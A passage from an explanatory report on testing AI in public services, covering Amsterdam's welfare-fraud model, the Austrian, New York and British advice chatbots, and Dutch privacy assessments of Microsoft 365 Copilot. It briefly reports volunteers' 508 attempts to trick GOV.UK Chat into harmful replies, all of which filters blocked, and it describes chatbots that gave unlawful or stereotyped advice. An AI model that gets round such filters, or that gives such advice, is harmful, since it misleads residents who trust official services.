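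The safeguards led the city to stop the pilot, but only after people had faced real investigations. The city could have learned much of the same at less risk by running the corrected model on new applications while caseworkers chose which ones to investigate without seeing its output. It could then have reviewed a random sample of cases, including some that the model had not flagged. The mismatch between the training data and ordinary applications was also visible before the pilot began.

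The critics are right that no bias test can show whether a city should profile welfare applicants. But stopping the model did not end the unfairness, because Amsterdam returned to caseworkers whose selection of applicants was, by the city's own analysis, biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told the reporters that many of de Zwart's objections applied to the caseworkers too. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times.

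The condition that ended the project was also flawed because it required certainty that the model did not discriminate. No pilot of any size can provide that certainty, and the caseworkers could not have met that standard either. A better rule would have specified in advance how large a difference between groups the city would accept and how many cases it needed to measure a difference of that size.

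### What carries over to a language model

Some of Amsterdam's methods do not transfer to a bought assistant. A town cannot reweight a language model's training data, because it does not have the data. It also cannot reduce the model's input to 15 chosen features. The names, spelling and choice of words in a housing claim reveal a good deal about the claimant's origin, even if the form doesn't ask for nationality. A language model also does not produce a list of contributions that add up to its answer, so staff cannot inspect its reasons as they could with Smart Check. Weerts' report does not cover generative AI.

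The town can still compare error rates between groups, provided that staff can mark each output right or wrong, for example by checking whether a summary omits a decisive fact or an urgent claim ranks too low. It should choose the measure according to who is harmed by the error. Smart Check harmed people it wrongly flagged, but a system that ranks housing claims does most harm to families it passes over, so the town should compare the share of urgent claims that the system misses in each group.

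The benefits office should also expect to need new evidence after a correction. If it finds that the assistant ranks claims in halting German too low, it can rewrite the standing instructions, and the assistant may then rank the same test cases correctly. But officials will have fitted the instructions to those cases, so they need new cases to find out whether the problem is gone.

The hardest lesson to apply is to test on enough claims. If a system misses 10 per cent of urgent claims in fluent German and 20 per cent in halting German, the town needs about 200 urgent claims in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If the town receives 50 urgent claims a month and a tenth of them are in halting German, collecting 200 of those would take more than three years. The office will therefore have to take most of them from its old files and use the pilot to check whether this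 year's claims still resemble them.

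## Public advice chatbots in Austria, New York and Britain

Amsterdam tried its corrected model on nearly 1,600 applications before deciding whether to keep it. A chatbot on a public body's website can reach more people than that on its first day. Austria's employment service, the AMS, opened its careers chatbot, the Berufsinfomat, to everyone in January 2024. New York City launched its MyCity chatbot for business owners in 2023. The British government took almost three years to bring GOV.UK Chat from a first prototype to general release in its mobile app. All three chatbots rely on general-purpose language models and have given wrong answers, but tests with limited groups of users revealed many of GOV.UK Chat's errors.

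### How a chatbot answers from official pages

A language model that finished training last year does not know this year's benefit rates. Public chatbots therefore usually search official pages for passages that bear on the question and pass them to the model, which writes the answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The British Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how one such system works:

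1. Software selects current, authoritative guidance from the government's website and leaves out pages that contain personal data.
2. It splits each page into sections and keeps the headings with them, so that a paragraph about deadlines does not lose the name of the benefit.
3. A separate model turns every section, and the user's question, into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the search can find the sections closest to the question. It then moves newer and more relevant kinds of document up the list.
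4. The language model receives the question and these sections, with instructions to answer only from them and to cite them.
5. One filter blocks inappropriate questions, and another checks the answer before the user sees it.

The search can pick the wrong page, because two passages may mean nearly the same thing but apply to different people. General chatbots already make this kind of mistake. In The Local's *Why AI can give you the wrong advice about your employment rights* (2026), the Lower Austrian Chamber of Labour says that tools such as ChatGPT often mix up German and Austrian employment law. The two countries have different deadlines for claiming unpaid wages, so a worker who trusts the answer may lose money. A chatbot that searches only Austrian pages should avoid this confusion, but it could still confuse two similar pages on a town's website, such as one on housing support for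 tenants and one on housing support for homeowners.

The right page may also be out of date. The AMS checks its sources for changes every day, which keeps the chatbot consistent with the pages but does not help if nobody has updated them. The Government Digital Service scores answers for "groundedness" (whether they follow the retrieved text) and factual accuracy (whether their facts agree with the government's website), so neither score would reveal an error in the guidance itself.

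Finally, a chatbot's answer can leave out a real condition or add a false one. If the software splits a rule and its exception into separate sections, the search may find only the rule. The model may also fill a gap with something it learned in training, such as a two-year residence requirement that belongs to a different benefit. Users are unlikely to notice an invented condition, because it sounds like something an office would demand.

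These faults need different fixes, so a town should record the passages the search retrieved for each answer. If the search found the wrong page, rewriting the model's instructions will not help much.

### The Berufsinfomat

The Berufsinfomat went online on 3 January 2024. *Austria launches new chatbot to help job-seekers* (Previdelli, 2024) reports that Johannes Kopf, the head of the AMS, presented the chatbot as quick and fully automated guidance for people of all ages. Users soon published answers that embarrassed the service. A software developer found that the chatbot discriminated against women who disclosed their gender, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Austria’s Social Security Invests Over €50m in AI*.

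Eight days after the launch, three opposition members of parliament presented some of these answers to the minister. The screenshots in Lindner, Holzleitner and Kucharowits's *Inakzeptable Stereotypen und Bias bei der neuen AMS-KI* include a matched pair in which a woman and a man each wrote that they had one child and had completed two apprenticeships, without naming a trade, and asked which occupations the chatbot recommended.

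The chatbot suggested that the woman become a special-needs educator, a social education worker or a masseuse. It cited her interest in people, children and communication, which she had not mentioned. It suggested mechatronics, electrical engineering, warehouse logistics and food sales to the man. In another screenshot, it suggested jobs such as fashion designer and photographer to a gay man, although the members of parliament say he had given no details of his interests. It also told a person with HIV that software jobs could suit people with experience of screen readers, which help people with impaired sight. The search seems to have found general advice on disability, which would be the wrong-page fault.

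One pair of answers is weak evidence of bias, because such a difference can arise by chance. But the AMS had better evidence from staff tests before the launch. Kocher (2024), then the labour minister, told parliament that selected careers centre staff had tested an early version and that other AMS employees joined from 1 December 2023. The department for women's employment policy took part and reported gender-specific problems. The contractor worked on these but had not fixed all of them satisfactorily by the launch.

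The minister did not say how many questions the staff had tried or what result would have delayed the launch. After the staff's tests, the developers allowed questions outside the subject of careers and let the chatbot use more of the model's general knowledge. These two changes may have made matters worse. Mader, who heads the AMS section for careers information, blames the stereotypes on this general knowledge in *Mit unserem KI-Tool AMS-Berufsinfomat haben wir im AMS also eine schlagkräftige Antwort*, an interview from June 2026.

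The AMS reacted quickly. On 5 January it made the web page's code harder to inspect, which protected the system but also hindered outside scrutiny. By 19 January it had made changes concerning gender, nationality, sexual orientation, religion and disability. The main remedy for gender bias was a program that detects questions likely to produce a biased answer and rewrites them in neutral form before the search. For example, it might change "I am a woman with one child" to "I am a parent with one child".

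To build this program, the developers searched about 140,000 of users' past questions. They used keywords to find about 5,000 in which gender might matter, and put together a test set of about 1,000. They refined the program on this set, then checked it on 100 to 200 questions drawn at random from the same set. A good result would therefore be weak evidence of how the program handles new questions, and Kocher gave no result. If the AMS had tried 200 new questions and found no biased answers, it could have said with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1.5 per cent of such questions still produced a biased answer.

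OECD's *Berufsinfomat* (2025) lists the chatbot as active and names only a redesign and work on gender bias as major updates. According to Mader, it was still running in June 2026, and the AMS holds monthly meetings on its content and analyses negative feedback. Feedback can reveal a broken link or a wrong salary, but a woman who is advised to become a masseuse does not see what the chatbot would have suggested to a man. To find unequal treatment, the AMS has to ask the same question as a woman and as a man and compare the answers.

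### The Berufsinfomat under the AI Act

The AMS would now very probably be the Berufsinfomat's provider, because it commissioned the system, offers it under its own name and decides which sources the system may use. It would not matter that the federal computing centre launched and maintains the chatbot under contract, as a ministerial answer from the Austrian Parliament (2024) explains, or that OpenAI supplied the model. The months of adaptation, the editorial system filled with AMS content and the purpose-built bias filter look much more like having a system developed than like putting a name on a finished product. The best counter-argument is that the AMS did buy a finished product, since Lindner and colleagues cite a newspaper report that the same software guides tourists around Basel.

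As provider, the AMS must follow the Act's disclosure rule for chatbots and, since 2 December 2026, its marking rule. The Berufsinfomat is probably not high-risk, because it gives general careers information and does not select applicants or decide who receives support. If so, the AMS could launch the same chatbot again under the Act without a bias test, although equality law would still apply to its advice. The classification could change if the AMS used the chatbot to choose candidates for vacancies. Mader sees great potential for AI in matching jobseekers with employers, but the AMS would have to examine such a system separately.

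### MyCity

New York's chatbot gave advice that could have exposed its users to legal action. The news organisations The Markup and The City tested it in 2024 and found that it told business owners they could take a share of their workers' tips, according to VICE's *Zohran Mamdani discontinues NYC’s troubled chatbot*. It also advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy for people on low incomes.

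The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) quotes a panel discussion in which Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, recalled a lawsuit over wrong advice from an Air Canada chatbot. He said government must not "lose that kind of trust even one time". A manager at Nuvalence, a company that worked on the city's chatbot, said on the recording that the partners worked through concerns, "but not as a means to slow things down".

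The city does not appear to have published any pre-launch test results. The reporters could find the faults without special access or technical skill, by typing in ordinary questions and comparing the replies with the law. Any of the city's lawyers could have done the same before the launch.

The city left the chatbot online after the reports. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called this "reckless and irresponsible" in NYU Tandon's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*. Eric Adams, the mayor at the time, argued that improvements would make it the best chatbot, according to TechRadar's *Zohran Mamdani is set to kill off New York’s functionally unusable business*. The chatbot was advising the public on an official website, so this was not the reasonable defence it could have been for a small pilot with volunteers.

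The New York chatbot stayed online for almost two more years. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that the city would shut it down. He was explaining a $12 billion budget gap, and said the chatbot was "functionally unusable" and cost about half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that building the chatbot's foundations alone had cost nearly $600,000, and that the city had not yet set a date to take it down. VICE later reported that Mamdani had shut it down.

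The chatbot was a small part of a larger programme, also called MyCity. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* found poor management of both the project and its contracts. The programme had cost $100 million by the time of the report.

### GOV.UK Chat

The British government let more people use its chatbot at each stage.

| Stage | Users | Evidence collected |
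|---|---|---|
| 2023, phases 1–3 | Government staff | Experts' ratings; attempts by colleagues to make it misbehave |
| 2023, phase 4 | A dozen | Early reactions, which were positive |
| 2023, phase 5 | 1,000 invited | 157 survey replies; experts' ratings of sample answers |
| Web pilot, from 2024 | 10,136, who asked 23,838 questions | Manual scores for 1,084 answers; 576 surveys; 99 usability tests |
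| App pilot, 2025 | 641, who asked 2,670 questions in four weeks | Review of answers to 1,338 questions within its scope; 45 surveys |
| Quiet release in the app, 26 March 2026 | More than 7,800 by mid-May | More than 15,000 questions; monitoring |
| Official launch in the app, 14 May 2026 | Any app user who opts in | Continued monitoring |

After phase 5 of the Government Digital Service's chatbot experiment, nearly 70 per cent of survey respondents found the answers useful and just under 65 per cent were satisfied. But *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) explains that the service held back from launching the chatbot because its answers were not accurate enough for an official website. In a few cases the chatbot presented false information as fact, mostly after ambiguous or inappropriate questions. Some users also dismissed the risk of error because they trusted the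 government's website. This is a problem for any public body, because people who trust it are more likely to use its chatbot and less likely to check the answers.

The developers then improved the search, changed models and taught the chatbot to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. By March 2026 its accuracy score had risen from 76 to 90 per cent, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Human experts and automated tools together produce the score. An answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published guidance, and many of the answers that failed covered only part of the question.

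An incomplete answer can still do harm. A claimant who is told how to claim a benefit but not the deadline may lose as much as one who is given the wrong deadline. The chatbot answers 88 per cent of the questions within its scope. If the accuracy score covers only the questions it answers, then of every 1,000 questions within its scope, about 120 get no answer and another 88 get a flawed one. The published average does not show how many of those 88 answers omit or misstate something that changes what the user should do, which a public body would need to know to judge the risk.

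In the app survey, 33 of 45 respondents (73 per cent) found the chatbot useful and 29 (64 per cent) were satisfied. With so few replies, the true share of satisfied users could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 77 per cent. Satisfaction was almost the same as in 2023, although accuracy had improved a great deal since the earliest measurement. In a separate study, satisfaction rose when the team simulated faster answers. A town should therefore not use satisfaction as a substitute for checking whether answers are right.

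It is also unclear how much better the chatbot is than the website it searches. When a reader asked about this in 2024, the project's lead data scientist replied that the team had not directly compared it with search or browsing. The later usability tests, in which 99 people each carried out five timed tasks, came closer to the medical trial's method of testing people and chatbot together. In its summary of the findings, the digital service did not report how many tasks they completed correctly.

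The results on security are stronger. Users made 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into giving an inappropriate or harmful reply, and the digital service says that its filters stopped them all. If future attempts are similar, their success rate is probably below 0.6 per cent, though a skilled attacker may try something that no volunteer thought of.

The release followed the plan in the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025), which put the app first and the website later. Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026) reports that the app had 563,000 registered users in the week of the launch. In August, the Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still called the chatbot experimental. The agency had planned to start testing a website version later in 2026, but does not appear to have announced a general release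 there by early December.

### Could a benchmark have found the faults?

| Fault | What a general benchmark could show | A test that would find it |
|---|---|---|
| Berufsinfomat: different careers for women and men | That the model tends to stereotype | Put 200 questions to the finished chatbot twice, changing only the gender |
| MyCity: unlawful advice on tips and tenants | Very little, because the right answer depends on local law | Have the city's lawyers write 50 questions and mark the replies |
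| GOV.UK Chat: incomplete answers | Very little, because the right answer is on the government's own pages | Have subject experts compare answers with the guidance |

A benchmark could have come closer to preventing the Austrian failure than the others. Tests for prejudice in language models existed well before 2024, and a poor score would have been a warning. But the score could not have shown whether the AMS's search and instructions kept the prejudice out of the answers, and the women's department had already seen that they did not. The AMS had no rule allowing its staff's findings to stop the launch.

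Some newer benchmarks use questions closer to those people ask public bodies. One is the Public Interest AI Trust Benchmark from Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, which has published its first report on it. The report's title, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, suggests that answers can change from one day to the next, which is a reason to run any such test more than once.

### The cost of waiting

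According to the government's announcement, *Millions to get faster easier access to government support*, some official call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, and research suggests that the chatbot could answer up to half of callers' questions. On those figures, each month that British caution delayed the chatbot left many people on hold. But this benefit is still a projection. In its first seven weeks, without publicity, the chatbot handled about 15,000 questions, far fewer than the number of calls one of those centres takes in a day.

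Delaying an official chatbot does not stop people from using AI either. The Lower Austrian Chamber of Labour says that a growing number of people turn to ChatGPT, Gemini and similar tools before they contact its advisers. The Government Digital Service says its chatbot scores higher on government-related questions than widely used consumer assistants. If that is correct, some people who had to wait for the official chatbot got worse answers elsewhere, though they may have been more willing to doubt those answers than official ones.

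A town can roughly compare the time residents lose if it delays a chatbot with the harm the chatbot's wrong answers would do. Suppose its telephone line takes 200 calls a day, a chatbot could answer half of them, and each call takes the resident ten minutes. If the town delays the chatbot by 60 working days, residents spend 1,000 hours on calls it could have answered. Suppose also that 1 per cent of the chatbot's 6,000 answers in that time would have been seriously wrong. If one in ten of the residents who received them lost housing support as a result, six families would be affected. If each lost one month's support of €300, the total would be €1,800, and most people would probably accept the chatbot. If each lost a year's support, the total would be €21,600, and some of the families might lose their homes.

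The errors that matter most in this comparison come from a few kinds of question, mainly about deadlines and entitlement, so the town can release the chatbot in stages by topic as well as by number of users. The AMS decided from the start not to use AI for legal and benefit questions. GOV.UK Chat answers questions about benefits but does not attempt to give advice, and according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), it tells users when to check the original guidance. A town could start with forms and opening hours, and leave residents' own claims to a clerk until it has tested the chatbot's answers about them.

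Staff are good first users because they can recognise a wrong answer. The AMS always meant the Berufsinfomat to serve the public and to help its careers advisers prepare for interviews. It could have given the advisers the chatbot for a few months before opening it to everyone. By 20 January 2024, seventeen days after the launch, users had asked about 140,000 questions, more than five times as many as both large British pilots collected.

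Small stages can still miss rare faults. If a chatbot invents a condition in 1 answer out of 500, there is only about an 11 per cent chance that a dozen users asking five questions each will encounter the fault. In a pilot the size of the British web trial, it would occur about 48 times, but reviewers who read 1,084 of the answers would expect to see it only twice. Before each stage, the town should decide how many answers someone will read and which findings would stop the next stage from going ahead.

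## The Dutch government's assessments of Microsoft 365 Copilot

Most public bodies will buy the same office assistant as thousands of other organisations rather than build a chatbot, and each will have to decide whether the assistant may handle residents' data. In the Netherlands, two central bodies have done part of this work for the others: SLM Rijk, a team at the Ministry of Justice that negotiates with Microsoft, Google and Amazon for central government, and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research institutions.

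In December 2024 the Dutch government and SURF, the IT cooperative for Dutch education and research institutions, published data protection impact assessments of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft programs and can search an organisation's own files. The assessors found four high risks. By September 2025, after talks with Microsoft, SURF had lowered two of them to medium and the other two to low.

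### How the assessors worked

SURF's first report was 213 pages long, according to the news site Computable. PONT Data&Privacy's *SURF advises against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for now* (2024) explains that SURF produced the report with the consultancy Privacy Company and looked at use by staff and adult students. Much of the work compared what Microsoft had promised with what its software did.

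The Dutch government's contract makes Microsoft a "processor", a company that may handle personal data only on its customer's instructions. PONT Data&Privacy's *Privacy risico's voor Microsoft Copilot in kaart* reports that the assessors found Microsoft processing data outside those instructions without being open about it, which a town could not have learned from the contract alone.

For the 2025 update, Privacy Company intercepted the network traffic while people used Copilot on Windows, on a Mac and in a browser. PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist* (2025) reports 208 different telemetry events, which are usage records that software automatically sends to its maker. Interception shows what data leaves the user's computer, but not what Microsoft does with that data or how long it keeps it.

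The assessors therefore also made access requests under the GDPR, which gives people the right to see the data an organisation holds about them. The first replies were incomplete and hard to understand. Microsoft later explained that some fields were empty because it collects no data for them.

Finally, they gave Copilot test prompts. When asked about international data transfers, it suggested five recent scientific papers with different titles, but the reference for all five was the same article, one of ten stored in the organisation's SharePoint (Microsoft's system for shared files). This kind of error is easy to miss in an office, because a clerk who only checks that a source exists will find one. A handful of prompts can show that such errors occur, but not how often.

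### The four risks

The table combines the municipal security service's description of the 2024 findings with the published accounts of the 2025 update.

| High risk in December 2024 | Main cause | Microsoft's response by September 2025 | New rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users cannot see the data about their own use | Poor replies to access requests | Better access and explanations | Low |
| Customers do not know what Microsoft collects | No documentation of the exact types of data | Fuller documentation | Low |
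| Someone could link coded usage data back to a person | Storage for as long as the user remains a customer, plus 180 days | Limit of 18 months | Medium |
| Copilot generates false or incomplete data about people | Unreliable answers that users may not question; opaque filters | Promised changes to the interface; little detail on a new filter | Medium |

Three of the four risks arose largely because outsiders did not know what Microsoft was doing. When a risk is rated high because nobody can rule it out, better documentation can lower the rating even if the software stays the same. This helps a public body, which has to tell its staff how a supplier uses their data, but a lower rating does not necessarily mean that Copilot has become more reliable.

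The storage period mostly affects clerks, since the data describe how they use the program. Microsoft replaces names with codes, but a long record of one person's working hours and activities may still reveal who it is. Under the original terms, Microsoft could have kept a long-serving municipal employee's records for more than ten years. The new 18-month limit is a clear improvement, although Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) still calls it excessive. Customers can theoretically shorten the period by deleting a user's account, but this doesn't help current employees.

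For residents, the risk of false personal data matters most. Suppose a clerk asks Copilot to summarise the correspondence with a family, and the summary adds a debt that belongs to another family with the same surname. If the clerk copies it into the file, the family may not find out until the office refuses the family's claim. Microsoft prints a warning under every answer, but the assessors thought users were still too likely to overlook errors, partly because a chat window leads people to trust the answers more than they should. They wanted more "friction", meaning features that interrupt users and prompt them to check.

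Filters can cause the opposite error by removing something true. Microsoft has added a Workplace Harms filter, meant to stop Copilot from judging employees based on workplace messages. That aim is sensible, and the filter may keep a personnel department from asking which clerk deserves promotion. But it could also remove the central allegation from a summary of a complaint about a manager. PPC Land reports that Microsoft had published four sentences about the filter's purpose, and Privacy Company objected that customers could not switch it off or adjust it.

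According to Microsoft's position in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, 2026), Copilot supports users rather than decides for them, so users should review what it writes, and organisations should make sure users understand that it is a generative AI tool. Microsoft is right that it cannot check every summary in every town hall, but the experiments on hiring and medical advice give little reason to expect that users will catch the errors unaided. Microsoft also told the assessors that answers were becoming more reliable, but it did not share its measurements, which would have helped customers decide how much checking they need.

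### From red to amber

In its memo *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (18 December 2024), SLM Rijk told government organisations that they could not yet use Copilot lawfully. It had contacted Microsoft repeatedly and suggested solutions, but had received no concrete commitments. SURF advised its members not to use Copilot for now.

The memo did allow organisations to continue existing pilots of a manageable size if, for example, they supervised the pilots properly, avoided prohibited and high-risk uses under the AI Act, and did not aim the pilots at processing personal data.

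In IBD (2025), the Dutch municipalities' information security service also read the advice more narrowly. The assessors' main remedy for each high risk was to stop using Copilot until Microsoft had acted. The service added the words "for processing personal data", because a town that uses Copilot to write a notice about a street festival runs little or no privacy risk. The distinction is reasonable, but it relies on clerks to keep personal data out of a program that can search their e-mail.

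The publication seems to have had more effect than the earlier contacts. In a letter to SLM Rijk, Microsoft committed to explaining in more detail by 4 April 2025 what types of data it processes, why it processes them and how long it typically stores them. It also promised to look into ways for customers to evaluate the accuracy of Copilot's output themselves. A single town could hardly have obtained these commitments, because losing one town as a customer would matter less to Microsoft than losing a whole government.

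SURF announced the new ratings on 11 September 2025. The update lists two medium and nine low risks, and SURF no longer advises against all use. Privacy Company says the low risks are low only if each institution takes the recommended measures, and that SURF could raise the medium risks to high again if Microsoft does too little. The amber rating depended partly on measures that Microsoft had only announced, and other measures were confidential or impossible to verify.

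SURF planned to reassess Copilot after six months. On 27 May 2026, Kimmijser, Microsoft's public sector lead in the Netherlands, reported that the reassessment by SLM Rijk and SURF had left the advice unchanged, with the same two medium risks. His headline says that deployment "remains possible", which is a favourable way to describe cautious advice. He also writes that Copilot is the only AI product in the Netherlands to have had a full assessment of this kind. That seems wrong, or at least out of date, because Privacy Company's *New DPIA on EduGenAI* describes a full assessment of SURF's own alternative, which also found high risks.

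### What a central assessor cannot see

Microsoft states that Copilot shows users only data they already have permission to view. The municipal security service warns that Copilot can use poorly protected SharePoint documents even when the user lacks the necessary access. Both can be true if "necessary access" refers to who should see a file rather than who has permission to open it. In many offices, someone has shared a folder with all staff and forgotten about it. If the folder contains a colleague's sickness record, a clerk has formal permission to read it but would probably not find it unless Copilot quoted it in an answer.

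The New Zealand Public Service Commission's *M365 Copilot Privacy Impact Assessment* describes the same effect: Copilot "amplifies existing privacy risks" in the data an organisation already holds. Assessors in The Hague cannot find a folder that a municipality has forgotten. A municipality can label sensitive files and restrict access with Purview, a Microsoft tool, but according to the municipal security service this takes a great deal of work and most municipalities have not done it. Many also keep outdated files, so Copilot may correctly summarise a family's situation as it was four years ago.

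Some of the recommended settings involve a trade-off that only the town can judge. The service explains that administrators can switch off Copilot's access to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, to stop Microsoft from using the data for its own commercial purposes. Copilot's answers then become less accurate because they draw on older information. This will hardly affect a personnel department that drafts internal letters, but it might affect a clerk who asks about this year's housing rules, unless the town's own files contain the current rules.

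The service's strictest advice is that towns should never use Copilot with special categories of personal data, such as medical information. The service also passes on the assessors' recommendation to give no licences to accounts with access to sensitive data. Claims for housing support often mention a disability or an illness, so a benefits office that follows this advice cannot let Copilot summarise them, however well the town manages its folders. The service's note predates the lower ratings in the September 2025 update, but medical data is still as sensitive as before, so a town that wants to depart from the advice should have strong evidence from its own tests.

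### Can a small town afford to test?

The usual objection to local testing is that small public bodies lack the staff and money for it, and there is evidence for this. In a customer survey by SLBdiensten (2026), which supplies software licences to Dutch schools, lack of time and capacity was among the biggest problems for schools at every level of experience. Schools also struggled with complicated security settings and the uncontrolled growth of Teams and SharePoint. Even institutions with Microsoft's more expensive licences had often only partly organised access to data.

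Sharing one good assessment makes sense for the product itself, because it saves nearly all the work that public bodies would otherwise duplicate. If 300 towns each spent 200 hours intercepting traffic and reading Microsoft's documentation, they would spend 60,000 hours learning much the same thing, and most would lack the expertise to do it well.

It doesn't remove the local work, which small organisations seem to find hardest, judging by the schools' answers. Some of this work is quick, however, and two people could check access rights in an afternoon. The town can set up a test account with a clerk's permissions, put an invented letter about an invented colleague's illness in a folder that clerks should not see, and ask Copilot about it. The town should also ask open questions, such as what the files contain about staff illness, because these may turn up real documents in folders nobody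 thought of.

To look for outdated files, the office could write 40 questions whose answers changed in January and count how often Copilot gives last year's answer. Checking summaries takes longer. If a clerk needs ten minutes to compare each one with its file, 600 closed cases take 100 hours, or about two and a half weeks of full-time work. A town that can't spare that time can still use Copilot for letters and notices. Using it on claims without this check would be hard to justify, since the town would expect that use to save far more than 100 hours.

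Towns could pool their results, but the average can hide one town's high omission rate. Suppose ten towns each check 60 summaries and find no decisive fact missing. With 600 clean cases, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the average omission rate across the ten towns is below 1 in 200. But nine towns may have tidy files and no omissions, while the tenth has chaotic files and a rate of 3 in 100. The average is then within the limit even though the tenth town's rate is six times the limit, and there is about a one-in-six chance that its 60 cases contain no omissions. Pooling test questions and marking rules is safer, provided each town reports its own result.

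SURF also asks institutions that use Copilot to send it a copy of every complaint about inaccurate personal data or incorrect filtering. Pooling these complaints may reveal a fault that each institution has seen only once, but only if somebody noticed it.

### One assessment, many versions

Other governments have divided the work in the same way. NHS England's *Microsoft 365 Copilot template DPIA* gives English health and care organisations a form to adapt, and warns that the risk varies so much between uses that they may want separate assessments. The Danish agency Økonomistyrelsen completed the first version of its 245-page *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026) on 1 December 2025 and a second on 23 February 2026.

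Microsoft's *Build your own M365 Copilot DPIA* (2025) is a template for public sector customers that broadly follows a sample from the Irish data protection authority. It can save a town time in describing the product, but the Dutch reports are the better starting point for the risks because their assessors tested the product independently and had no interest in selling it.

A change to Copilot can suddenly make any of these documents outdated. TechRadar's *This new Microsoft 365 Copilot feature* describes "flex routing", which is on by default and can send some of Copilot's processing to the United States, Canada or Australia at busy times. If a town had copied a sentence about processing within the EU into its own assessment, that assessment would then contain a false statement. Somebody at the town hall has to read Microsoft's change notices and know which sentences in the assessment they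 affect.

The name Copilot can also mislead. SLM Rijk points out that Microsoft sells several assistants under that name and that its assessment covers only one. The Dutch benefits agency UWV, for instance, is piloting Copilot Chat, which the assessment does not cover. Dutch IT Channel's *UWV test Microsoft AI* reports that staff must first complete a basic AI course and may use the assistant only for general tasks, such as summarising public texts, without personal data or case files. These are good precautions, but they mean that the pilot's evaluation, due at the end of 2026, cannot show how the assistant would perform on benefit claims.

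### Useful is a different question from safe

Eindhoven University of Technology was running a pilot with 50 employees when the first assessment appeared. According to Cursor's *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365's Copilot*, the university's privacy team then had to work out the measures under which the pilot could continue. The University of Twente waited longer and planned to give Copilot to 250 employees from late September 2026, Kuipers (2026) reports in *Eerste UT'ers mogen aan de slag met Copilot365-AI*. Its head of information security cited the thorough shared assessment and strong demand from staff, many of whom were already using other AI tools. The university hopes to know by the end of the year how the 250 employees use Copilot.

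Pilots of this kind are a good way to find out whether people like a tool. The British Department for Business and Trade published an evaluation of its Copilot trial in August 2025. Most users were satisfied and reported saving time, but the evaluators found no robust evidence that this had made the department more productive. Even a proven productivity gain would not show how often Copilot attributes one person's debt to another, because a clerk saves the most time by accepting every summary unread.

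The town could design a pilot to answer both questions. A colleague could compare five of every 100 summaries that clerks use with the original file, and record the errors and the minutes saved. The town might find that checking every summary properly takes most of the time Copilot saves, which it should know before it pays for more licences.

### From data protection to fundamental rights

Alongside its data protection work, SLM Rijk began a fundamental rights and algorithms impact assessment of Copilot. The AI Act did not require one, but the team wanted experience with the method. It suspended the assessment after concluding that the existing Dutch assessment model was less suitable for a general-purpose system. The team said it would look for other methods and for guidance from the AI Office and the national supervisor.

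The difficulty probably arises more because SLM Rijk was assessing a product with many uses than because of the Dutch model. Article 27 avoids this problem because it starts from a deployer's particular use. A central body can still supply some of the material, and the Act's cross-reference rule lets a town copy relevant parts of its data protection assessment. The example in the table is a benefits office that wants to summarise claims, a use assumed to be high-risk.

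| Part of the rights assessment | What the shared work offers | What the town has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Process | How Copilot searches files and which data Microsoft receives | Which folders it searches, and what clerks do with a summary |
| People affected | Little, since SURF looked at staff and adult students | Claimants, their children and groups at particular risk |
| Risks of harm | False personal data, missing information, outdated files | How often these occur in the office, and what they cost a family |
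| Oversight | The warning that users may not notice errors | Who checks the summaries, and how much time they have |
| Measures after harm | Recommended settings and a model for collecting complaints | How a family gets a wrong decision corrected quickly |

The town would have to rate the risk itself rather than copy SURF's "medium" rating, which was for Copilot in education. A false reference there may spoil an essay, but the same fault in a benefits office could lead to a family losing its home.

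Guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor can help with the technical part. In autumn 2025 he revised his guidance on generative AI and published separate guidance on managing the risks of AI systems. The second document groups technical risks under fairness, accuracy, data minimisation, security and people's rights over their data. It is written for EU institutions and doesn't bind a town, but fairness is a useful addition to the four risks the Dutch assessors rated as high, because none of them directly concerns whether Copilot summarises a claim in halting German as well as one in fluent German.

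## An evidence file for one deployment, worked through

Suppose the town buys a website assistant that answers 50,000 questions a year about housing benefit, or roughly 960 a week. The town, the assistant and all their results are imaginary, but the statistical methods and the research behind them are real.

The assistant searches the town's own pages and explains rules, deadlines and forms. If a resident asks whether she qualifies, it passes the question to a clerk. The supplier's terms and sales material consistently exclude high-risk uses. The town is therefore the deployer of a system that is probably not high-risk, and the AI Act lets it launch the assistant without testing it. The head of the benefits office wants better grounds for launching it, so before the launch on 1 March 2027 she sets up an evidence file, which links each claim about the assistant's safety to the evidence for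 it, a person responsible and an expiry date.

### The safety case

Such a file is modelled on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the safety case's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) links its later spread to disasters such as the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

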